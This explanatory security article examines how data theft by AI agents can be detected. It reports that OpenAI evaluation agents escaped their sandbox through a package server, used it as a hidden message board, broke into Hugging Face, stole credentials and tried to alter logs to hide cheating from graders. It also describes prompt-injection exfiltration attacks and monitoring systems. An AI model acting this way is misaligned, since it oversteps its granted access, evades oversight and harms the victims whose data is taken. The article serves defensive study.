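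The agents had no direct route to the internet, but they could reach Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They used it as a relay to the internet and as a message board for each other. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access.

### Three weekend alerts at OpenAI

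OpenAI's monitoring later raised three alerts, all of them on a Saturday or Sunday.

| Date in 2026 | Cause of the alert | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network respond | Investigated, but let the evaluation continue |
| Sunday 5 July | Artifactory had become unavailable | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server |
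| Sunday 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls linked to Artifactory's accounts | Began stopping the evaluation the same day |

After the first alert, responders traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym run and correctly determined that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. Port sweeps are presumably common in tests of hacking ability, so this one would have been easy to excuse.

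The second alert came closest to a volume rule, but only by accident, because the agents were so active inside Artifactory that the server failed. Responders then found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server, with an unauthorised account and altered settings. But the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

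The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, started the response that uncovered the break-in at Hugging Face. It came eight days after the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers and six days after Hugging Face had cut them off. A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 secrets (stored passwords, keys and similar credentials) from OpenAI's cloud at 14:43, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A response delay of a few hours can leave enough time for theft when the stolen items are small and the intruder works quickly.

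On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies connected the incidents by comparing details like these, since neither had the whole sequence in its own logs.

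OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Whether a transfer rule would have warned OpenAI

None of the three alerts came from a transfer rule. OpenAI's report lists such rules only among the changes made afterwards, which include "exfiltration detection, and volumetric detection" on approved network connections, and it gives no thresholds. OpenAI also worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, on an outside assessment. That assessment covered the models' behaviour, not how well the network alerts worked.

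The new-destination rule would have had the best chance of detecting the agents. Artifactory normally fetched packages, presumably from a short, stable list of sites. On 8 July, agents used it to open a public bug tracker. A first-seen rule on the server's outbound connections would probably have fired then, about 76 hours before the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face. It might also have fired on 26 May, when agents first used Artifactory to reach arbitrary outside sites.

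This inference depends on three conditions. The rule would have to work without a minimum volume, since opening a web page sends very little data. OpenAI would need to log the destinations that Artifactory contacted on the agents' behalf. And someone would have to act on an alert that named a package server rather than an agent. The decision of 27 June suggests that the last condition was the least certain.

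The volume-baseline rule would probably have missed the theft at OpenAI, because it counts bytes sent and the agents stole the data by downloading it. On 12 July, they used Artifactory to download a private file of 731 MB. Counting bytes received might not have caught this either, since a server that fetches software all day might receive that much in ordinary use. The off-hours rule would have been no better, since automated evaluations can run at any hour.

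OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence that the system would detect the next one.

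### A weekend alert that woke nobody

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to triage security data. The company says this system helped it detect the intrusion by correlating signals in the data.

The signals came from the SIEM, software that watches running programs, and other security tools, and each was ambiguous on its own, according to PacketSafari (2026). Together they gave a coherent picture of an attack, but the system rated its severity too low and didn't wake the on-call team quickly enough. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* instead reports that the signals were never correlated while the attack was running. Hugging Face's own disclosure fits the first account better. The difference matters because engineers would fix a missing correlation with a better rule, but a low rating by changing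 the severity settings.

The agents first read confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face's disclosure, published that Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", so it doesn't show how long it took for a person to review the first signals.

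Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change would help with any rule, including the three transfer rules. It would not have helped with a signal the system rated too low, so the company also had to improve its detection.

A rule that flags events outside office hours would have matched much of this activity. However, the agents were working through servers that process datasets automatically, presumably every weekend, so the alert would probably not have stood out.

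### What the agents took

The thefts varied greatly in size. These are the main ones in OpenAI's account:

| Data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset | 10 rows |
| Rows from another private dataset | A "small subset" |
| Private archive from CyberGym, another hacking test | 16 MB, uploaded in five encrypted parts |
| Private CyberGym file | 731 MB |
| Source code | Four private repositories |
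| Credentials | Keys and tokens for cloud services, databases, the company network and messaging |

A volume rule could not reasonably catch ten rows. Even the 16 MB archive would be ordinary traffic on a platform that distributes datasets. The 731 MB file might have stood out if Hugging Face kept a baseline for each user's private files, but not against the platform's total traffic. The credentials were probably the most dangerous items on the list, and they would contain very little data.

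Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, counts 56 exfiltration actions among roughly 17,600, or 0.3%. A company that monitored only data transfers would have missed the rest, including the theft and use of the credentials that made the transfers possible.

The new-destination rule was more likely to work. The agents passed commands and results through public services, including text-sharing sites, file-drop sites and a service that records web requests. As noze points out, these sites have good reputations, so a rule that checks for known malicious domains would not have fired. The new-destination rule ignores reputation. If a server that processes datasets had never contacted a text-sharing site before, the first connection would probably have raised an alert.

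The agents also uploaded stolen data to public datasets on Hugging Face itself. A rule could have flagged these uploads only if its key included the receiving account or dataset, as with uploads to a thief's account at an approved file-sharing service.

Outsiders could see the uploads. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, reports that a threat-monitoring service found two public repositories that the agents were using and catalogued 544 objects in them. The uploads ran from 17:01 UTC on Saturday to 01:38 on Sunday, at about one object a minute. A rule that counted the files arriving in a new repository from production servers might have detected the pattern, but none of the published accounts tests this.

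After the incident, Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers can switch on. This suggests that much of the behaviour was recognisable. But Elastic sells the rules and knew what had happened when it chose them. A fairer test would also run the rules on Hugging Face's ordinary logs.

### What the logs could prove afterwards

The more than 17,000 events in Hugging Face's disclosure were actions by the intruder, not SIEM alerts. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline from 27 July, explains where the record came from. According to passages quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, investigators recovered the agents' own logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, then compared them with records from Hugging Face's systems. Most victims of data theft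 never obtain the thief's logs, so they should not expect to reconstruct an incident in this much detail.

The actions were spread unevenly over five days:

| Day in July | Actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 |

Saturday accounts for 44% of the total. Most of the work in the first two days happened on other organisations' systems, where Hugging Face had no logs of its own.

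Hugging Face used language models to read the logs, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent to another company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

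Hugging Face used network flow logs to rule out bulk extraction from an internal database that the agents had read, according to noze. But OpenAI's chronology lists a "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud environment on 13 July. Both can be true if the flow-log finding covers only the database, as noze's summary suggests. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets.

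OpenAI's investigation also supports keeping logs where agents cannot change them. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received. PacketSafari recommends comparing three records: what the agent said it would do, what its tools recorded, and what the network and target systems recorded. A mismatch between them is a reason to investigate further.

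### The theft through Salesloft Drift

The second case involves stolen credentials rather than a fault in the agent. Drift is a website chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of clients, sales and support requests. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one service sign in to another without a password.

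Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The tokens let them query customers' Salesforce accounts as if they were Drift. Google's threat-intelligence team dates the queries from 8 August to at least 18 August, and told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

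The thieves took large volumes of data from Salesforce records of support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). They were mainly looking for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys, which customers sometimes include in support requests. Wiz reports that on 9 August they also used stolen tokens to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift.

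Salesloft gave the first public signal on 20 August, 12 days after the first known query. It said it had detected a security issue that day and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. The notice did not mention that attackers had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned about the data theft on 26 August, 18 days after the first known query. A customer that relied on these announcements would have learned of the theft only after the known queries had ended.

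A volume-baseline rule would very probably have fired sooner at a company that kept detailed Salesforce logs. Suppose Drift normally read 300 records a day for one customer, and someone using its token exported 200,000 support cases (both numbers are invented). Any of the formulas would flag that export, as long as the baseline was built from Drift's activity alone.

The customer's own network logs would have been useless. The data went from Salesforce's servers to the thieves without passing through the customer's network.

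The new-destination rule needs an adjustment for this kind of theft. The thief signs in and collects the data, so the destination is the address the query came from. If Drift's servers normally connected from a few known addresses, a query from any other address would count as new. Whether this would have worked depends on how stable those addresses were. The off-hours rule would probably have added nothing, because website visitors can start a chat at any time.

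A prompt alert might have come too late for the first victims. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst who said that the thieves used a Python tool to automate the theft at each organisation. But the thefts from 700 organisations were spread over 11 days, an average of about 64 a day. If one of the first victims had noticed and told Salesloft, which could revoke the tokens for everyone, many of the others might have lost nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports that Salesloft did revoke the connections between Drift and Salesforce once it detected the problem.

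The thieves deleted the query jobs they had run, but TheNote's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, summarising Google's advisory, says that other logs remained available for forensic analysis. That mattered because victims needed to know which records the thieves had read before deciding which passwords and keys to replace. The deletions could also have triggered a simple alert, probably with few false alarms, because a chat agent has little reason to delete query jobs.

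### A one-hour theft and a Medicare portal

In the third case, the attacker used an AI agent to steal data. On 10 May 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an intrusion that it described as "AI-agent-led" from the moment the attacker gained entry. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the attacker entered through a publicly accessible programming notebook, found two cloud credentials, and stole data from a PostgreSQL database. The whole sequence took less than an hour.

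An hourly rule might not run until such a theft is over. The stolen cloud credentials were also used from 11 network addresses. A rule that groups activity by address would split it into 11 parts, so grouping by credential is safer. A first-seen rule might have flagged the addresses as new, but they belonged to a widely used Cloudflare service, and a company that already received traffic from it might have considered them normal. These are inferences from Zero Hunt's short second-hand account, which does not establish how much data left the database or which alert, if any, came first.

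Another OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government in September. Some companies don't keep detailed logs for the one to three months it took OpenAI to find out. The dates don't show whether any data left the portal, so they can't be used to judge the transfer rules.

### The cases compared

The delays in the table run from the first known theft or access. The last column is inference throughout.

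| Incident | First signal | Delay | What the intruder took | Would a transfer rule have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI saw it | Identity-activity alert on 19 July | 8 days | Nothing left OpenAI in bulk; stolen data arrived | New-destination: probably, on 8 July |
| Hugging Face break-in, as Hugging Face saw it | Correlated signals from several tools | Under 3 days | Test solutions, source code and credentials | New-destination: probably. Volume-baseline: doubtful |
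| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft's own detection | 12 days | Large volumes of Salesforce records | Volume-baseline: very probably, with the right logs |
| Sysdig's case | Unclear | Unclear; theft took under an hour | Data from a database | Possibly, but perhaps too late |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | 1 to 3 months | Unclear | Cannot be judged |

The first row leaves out the two earlier alerts at OpenAI because they came before the break-in. If those alerts count as warnings of the break-in, OpenAI had its first alert two weeks before Hugging Face lost any data.

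### Why published cases are a biased sample

Transfer rules may catch a larger share of thefts than this table suggests, because companies have little reason to publicise a theft that a rule stopped on the first night. Suppose a rule stops 60 of 100 attempted thefts, and 3 of those 60 become public. The other 40 succeed, and 10 of them become public because the losses are too large to hide or an outsider notices. The rule stopped 60% of the attempts, but it stopped the theft in only 3 of the 13 public cases, or 23%.

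Thefts that nobody noticed are missing from the published cases too, and they probably include many small ones. The published cases come disproportionately from organisations that kept enough logs to describe what had happened, so they may overstate how much a typical company could reconstruct.

Most of the accounts come from the companies involved or from firms that sell security products. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and several details in its report, such as the shared storage account, match what Hugging Face found independently. The reported sequence of events is therefore fairly reliable. The explanations of why people didn't respond sooner are harder to check from outside.

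The Hugging Face case is also unusual, which limits what other companies can learn from it. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and had given them a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. A finance agent that sends payment files every night is much less likely to behave this way on its own. The Salesloft Drift theft is a closer comparison, because it required only a valid token and a customer that wasn't monitoring how much data the agent's account read.

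## Thefts that transfer rules cannot see

Some thefts look ordinary in time, destination, size and identity, and others leave the customer no record. Better thresholds don't help when the stolen data is very small, when the agent rewords it, when it leaves from the AI provider's servers, or when many identities each take a little.

### Small secrets

A 32-character password takes up 32 bytes. The finance agent's nightly volume has a standard deviation of 12.9 MB, about 400,000 times as much, so no volume rule could detect the theft of a password. The cumulative-sum test, which catches slow leaks, wouldn't detect it either, because a thief needs to take a password only once.

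Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, measured how often a secret of this kind can leave through an agent's web tool. They gave an agent a company knowledge base containing one secret and asked it to summarise a web page with hidden instructions. An attack succeeded if the secret reached a server they controlled. They tested 28 models on 12 versions of each of 89 injected texts, a total of 1,068 attempts per model.

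| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano and four others | 0.0% |

The rate was below 2% for 15 of the 28 models, and larger models were not clearly safer. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page and used no defences outside the model, so these figures don't measure the chance that a company's agent will leak a secret. But they tried each text only once, and a real attacker can keep trying. At a rate of 1.9%, about 20 of the 1,068 attempts succeeded. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a company should test the one it uses now.

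In a theft like this, the data-access log would show the agent reading the knowledge base, which is its job, and the flow log would show a short web request. A proxy log would contain the secret itself if the company decrypts web traffic and logs full URLs, but an analyst would have to know what to search for. The receiving server might be new to the agent, but the request would fall below the new-destination rule's 5 MB minimum, which is needed to make the rule practical for a browsing agent.

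### Reworded data

A compromised agent could read the 2,000 MB ledger and email out one paragraph that names the ten largest customers and what each pays. At about 1 kB, the paragraph is too small to trigger the volume-baseline rule. DLP software also misses it because the paragraph shares no sentence with the ledger and omits the account numbers and phrases the software looks for.

Rewording can also remove a sensitivity label. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls this "semantic laundering". If *t* is the original text and φ(*t*) is the model's version of it, laundering happens when:

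labels(φ(*t*)) ⊂ labels(*t*)

In other words, the new text has lost at least one label but kept its meaning. In the paper's example, a note covered by a confidentiality agreement describes a bug in "Project Titan". After two rewordings it becomes "Improved login security", and a system that assigns labels by keyword no longer marks it as protected. The note has also lost most of its confidential content by then, so the example is milder than the definition suggests. The paragraph about the ten customers is more dangerous because it still contains the facts without the keywords.

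The company's logs would record that the agent had read the ledger and that someone had sent a short email, but they might not record what connected the two. According to trackr.live, Microsoft 365's audit log lists the documents Copilot used but by default doesn't include the user's prompt or Copilot's answer. The new-destination rule could still fire if the recipient was new.

### Leaks from the provider's servers

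Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that gathers material for a report, can be connected to a user's Gmail account. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a flaw the company found in this mode in 2025. An attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions, which worked without the user clicking anything. When the user later asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message and sent them to the attacker's server.

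Radware claims the final version of the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. It told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix.

The request to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's systems, so the customer's web gateway and endpoint software had nothing to record. The mail log would have shown the attacker's email arriving. Google may also have logged ChatGPT reading the mailbox, but the user had asked for that. The request's destination would presumably have appeared only in OpenAI's records. According to Radware, earlier demonstrations by other researchers leaked data when the user's own interface displayed content from the attacker, such as an image. A company proxy could have recorded the request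 for that content.

Radware was recruiting testers for a product that protects agents, so it benefits from showing that existing defences miss such thefts. But its point about where the request started is true whichever product a company buys.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) lists related problems in other services. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let hidden prompts extract sensitive data (CVE-2025-32711), and a bug at the project-management company Asana exposed data to other customers. An unofficial connector for the email service Postmark sent attackers a blind copy of every message. The agent's record would probably have shown only the recipient it had chosen, but the email service's log might also have shown the attackers' address.

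### Thefts spread over many identities

Suppose a thief controls 200 agents that all behave like the finance agent, and takes an extra 10 MB through each, for a total of 2,000 MB, the size of the ledger. Each agent's average rises from 410 to 420 MB, well under the mean limit of 449 MB. On a typical night only two or three of the 200 would exceed the limit, and an analyst would probably put those alerts down to ordinary variation.

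A rule on the group's total would detect the theft much more reliably. The 200 agents normally send 82,000 MB between them. If their volumes vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 12.9 × √200, or about 182 MB, so an extra 2,000 MB is about 11 standard deviations above normal. But the company has to know in advance which agents to group, and nobody may think to group agents from different departments. The agents' volumes may also rise together at the end of the month, which would make the total vary more than this calculation assumes.

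The agents can also divide the work by task. One copies confidential data into a shared folder, and another sends it out from there. The permissions would allow both steps and the data-access log would contain both, but a rule that groups entries by identity would never link them.

### Sequences of tool calls

The rule that trackr.live proposes for Copilot looks for a read from a sensitive site followed within 90 seconds by a message to someone outside the company. It doesn't inspect the message, so rewording the data doesn't evade the rule.

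The unnamed author expects hundreds of alerts a day at a company with 5,000 users, many of them from assistants who summarise board papers for their bosses. The number should fall to between 10 and 30 if the rule also requires a second sign, such as a recipient the user hasn't written to in 30 days or a document that the agent opened and the user didn't. Both figures are estimates. The author concedes that the rule will miss a patient thief who uses a familiar recipient.

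Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, built a more elaborate system called AScope. It combines two kinds of record: the agents' messages and tool calls, and the operating system's record of programs, files and network connections. AScope links these events into a graph and scores the paths through it:

```
event score = sensitivity of the data involved
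              × weight for the type of operation
              × (1 + β if the destination is untrusted)

path score  = sum of the event scores, each multiplied by
              γ ^ (time between that event and the last one)
```

Both weights are configurable, and γ is at most 1, so older events usually count for less. A language model then reviews the highest-scoring paths to check whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data went to an untrusted destination, and whether an agent gained powers it shouldn't have.

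AScope's scoring could undervalue data that a thief copies a day before sending it. If γ were 0.9 per hour, a copy made 24 hours before the upload would contribute only 8% of its score. AScope also reduces web addresses to their base domain before checking whether they are trusted, so a thief's account at an approved file-sharing service would count as trusted.

The researchers first tested AScope on 645 recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests, which contain no operating-system data. The attack succeeded in 288 sessions and failed in 357. AScope flagged 284 of the successful attacks (98.6%), but also 81 of the failed ones (22.7%). AlignmentCheck, an existing detector that compares an agent's reasoning with its task, also flagged 284 successful attacks but only 35 failed ones (9.8%). Every session contained an attack, so these results don't measure how often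 either detector would flag ordinary work.

The second test used ten attack scenarios that the researchers built, this time with both kinds of record. AScope identified 55 of the 72 agents, programs, files and addresses involved in the attacks, and wrongly flagged two others. It reconstructed 13 of 23 complete attack paths and reported three false ones. Without the graph, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection, fell from 85.3% to 21.9%, which is good evidence that linking the events helps. Again, every scenario contained an attack.

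AScope is also slow. It took between 52 and 197 seconds to process one scenario of about 2,000 log entries, depending on the language model. Even at the faster speed, a million entries would take more than seven hours, so a company would probably run it only on sessions that a simpler rule had already flagged.

### Tracking data from source to output

Taint tracking marks data at its source and follows the mark to an output, such as an email. In ordinary software, a tracker can follow the exact bytes, but a language model may replace all of them. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which looks for three kinds of connection after an agent has finished its work:

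- content that reappears in the output, including in different words
- content that changed what the agent did without appearing in the output
- content that the agent stored in its memory and used in a later session

For the second kind, NeuroTaint removes or replaces the suspicious source and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the same action. For the finance agent, an engineer could mark supplier messages and the ledger as sources, and uploads and emails as outputs.

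The researchers wrote 400 test scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, material from the source reached or influenced the output. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. FIDES, an earlier system that relies mainly on whether a path exists between source and output, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Although NeuroTaint is designed to find reworded data, ten of its 13 misses involved indirect traces, mostly text that the agent had reworded repeatedly.

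The researchers used their own scenarios, and half of them were positive, a far higher share than any company would see. A false alarm rate of 8% would be far too high for a rule that runs on every agent session. Having Claude Opus 4.6 review NeuroTaint's findings removed all the false alarms in the test, but it also lowered the share of real cases found from 93.5% to 89.5%.

NeuroTaint works on completed sessions, so it can explain a leak but not stop one. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes systems that act earlier. CaMeL restricts how outside data can influence an agent's actions, and FIDES can enforce confidentiality labels while the agent runs.

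### Comparing actions with the assigned task

Attestation normally means proving that a computer is running the software it should. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, apply the idea to agents' behaviour on supercomputers, where many research groups share storage. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a signed profile based on its task. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send. The researchers point out that an agent's encrypted connection to its language model, which the site has to allow, can carry stolen data out.

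Software in each computer's operating system records the agent's file access, network connections and programs, and sends a signed report to a central checker every second. The checker compares the report with the profile. It also looks for one agent reading a file soon after another has written it, so that it can link the two halves of a theft split between agents. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

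On a real machine, AEGIS detected the researchers' four attacks in all three trials of each, typically within half a second. By then, each attack had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That would be a negligible part of the finance ledger, but it is enough to contain a password.

The researchers also replayed the attacks against simpler defences they set up for comparison. DLP, file auditing and strict sandboxing (isolating a program from the rest of the system) each caught two of the four attacks, and analytics applied to each agent separately caught none. In these replays, AEGIS caught an attack through a compromised tool only when it used a library of known injection texts, which is off by default.

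AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, but with so few actions, its false positive rate could still be as high as 6.9% (at 95% confidence, assuming the actions were independent). Four attacks are also too few to establish a detection rate. The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that AEGIS can only enforce the rules in an agent's profile. If the finance agent's profile allows it to read the whole ledger and send files to the accountant, the agent can send the accountant the whole ledger without violating the profile.

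### Decoy records

A decoy, or honeytoken, is a fake asset that nobody has a reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists user accounts, files, database records and credentials as the classic types. Using a decoy triggers an alert however small the decoy is, which makes decoys attractive for detecting password theft. Placement is important because an agent's normal work can also trigger alerts. If the finance agent's normal work included reading the ledger, a fake customer there would trigger an alert every night, whereas a fake password in a folder the agent never needs would not.

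Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against agents that were trying to export records from a mock service. In a first trial, a small model ignored decoys that sat beside a real leaked key and simply used the key. The main test put the decoy where the agent was already looking:

| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
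|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Real key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Real key replaced with a decoy | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the key prevented the thefts, and the decoy added a fast alert that identified the attacker. In a later trial, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but used the decoy instead, and the service cut it off. An agent may try anything that looks useful, including a decoy that people who know their jobs might leave alone, so a temporary block is a safer response than permanently revoking credentials. Ghifiardi used one mock service and small models, and told the agents in the main test where to look, so the result of 19 out of 20 may not apply elsewhere.

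*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that puts decoy credentials in the text a model reads and keeps the real ones in a separate store for the tools. The prototype also adds up signs of leakage over a conversation, but it doesn't cover credentials that an agent passes to a tool as part of a request, which is how the secret leaked in the web-search study.

### Whether insider analytics extend to agents

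Practitioners disagree about whether existing tools for catching insiders are enough. In *When AI agents go rogue*, Earnest (2026) argues that agents are a new class of insider. He recommends giving each agent its own identity, owner and baseline, and investigating when it departs from that baseline. Sharad made much the same case in a post for Splunk. OpenText and Splunk both sell software for this purpose, and Earnest markets OpenText's behaviour analytics. Neither post reports a test.

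The opposing argument is that a log of authorised actions cannot show that their purpose has changed. Li and colleagues write that the defender's toolkit "checks identity, but not intent". Errico and colleagues also warn that logging may miss attacks that resemble legitimate use. They too have commercial interests, since they work at companies that sell compliance software (Vanta), a gateway for agents (MintMCP) and threat detection (Darktrace).

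The disagreement depends on whether the new purpose changes anything the log records. In the Salesloft Drift theft, the volume probably changed so much that a baseline would have caught it. But if injected instructions make an agent send one password in an ordinary web request, the log may look normal. Earnest concedes that in some demonstrations the agents' activity "looked indistinguishable from normal usage", which is hard to reconcile with relying on baselines alone.

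The failure of per-agent analytics in the AEGIS study supports the sceptics only weakly, because the researchers built that version of analytics themselves and a commercial product might have caught something. Logs can still be useful even if the sceptics are right. AEGIS and AlignmentCheck both detect attacks from records of what the agent did, but they compare those records with a statement of its task instead of its past behaviour. A company that already has UEBA could start by adding the task statement to its alerts.

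### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Most of these methods need more information than the transfer rules do. NeuroTaint reads the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and its memory. AScope also records activity on the computer where the agent runs. If that computer is an employee's laptop, the records may cover much of the employee's day.

A full record of the Deep Research session in Radware's example would contain the name and address that the attacker stole. The log would then be another copy of the data for a thief to take, and security analysts could read messages meant only for the HR department. The paper on AScope advises companies to collect as little data as possible, restrict access to the logs and keep people involved in responding to alerts.

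For the finance agent, a reasonable compromise is to keep tool names, file identifiers and destinations for a year, but full prompts for only 30 days. Analysts could open the prompts only for a session with an alert, and the system could log each time they did. However, the company could not reconstruct a reworded leak that it discovered two months after it happened, because the prompts would be gone.

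### Limits on access and outbound traffic

Some of these thefts are easier to prevent than to detect. An agent is especially exposed when it can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send data outside. Errico and colleagues call this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term they credit to Willison. Removing any one of the three blocks the usual route from an injected instruction to a leak.

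| Theft | Limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Password in a web request | Tools fetch credentials themselves, so the model never reads them | Engineers have to adapt each tool |
| Reworded ledger | The agent can read only the payment records it needs | New tasks need new permissions |
| Leak from the provider's servers | A research agent can use the mailbox or the open web, but not both | Reports can't combine the two |
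| Data passed between agents | Agents on different projects have separate folders | Sharing requires approval |

These limits also have to cover requests made from the provider's servers. Deep Research opened web addresses from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own list of approved sites would not have stopped the leak. Radware found no restrictions on those addresses comparable to the ones ChatGPT's interface places on images. Unless the provider offers a list of approved sites, the customer can only choose which accounts to connect.
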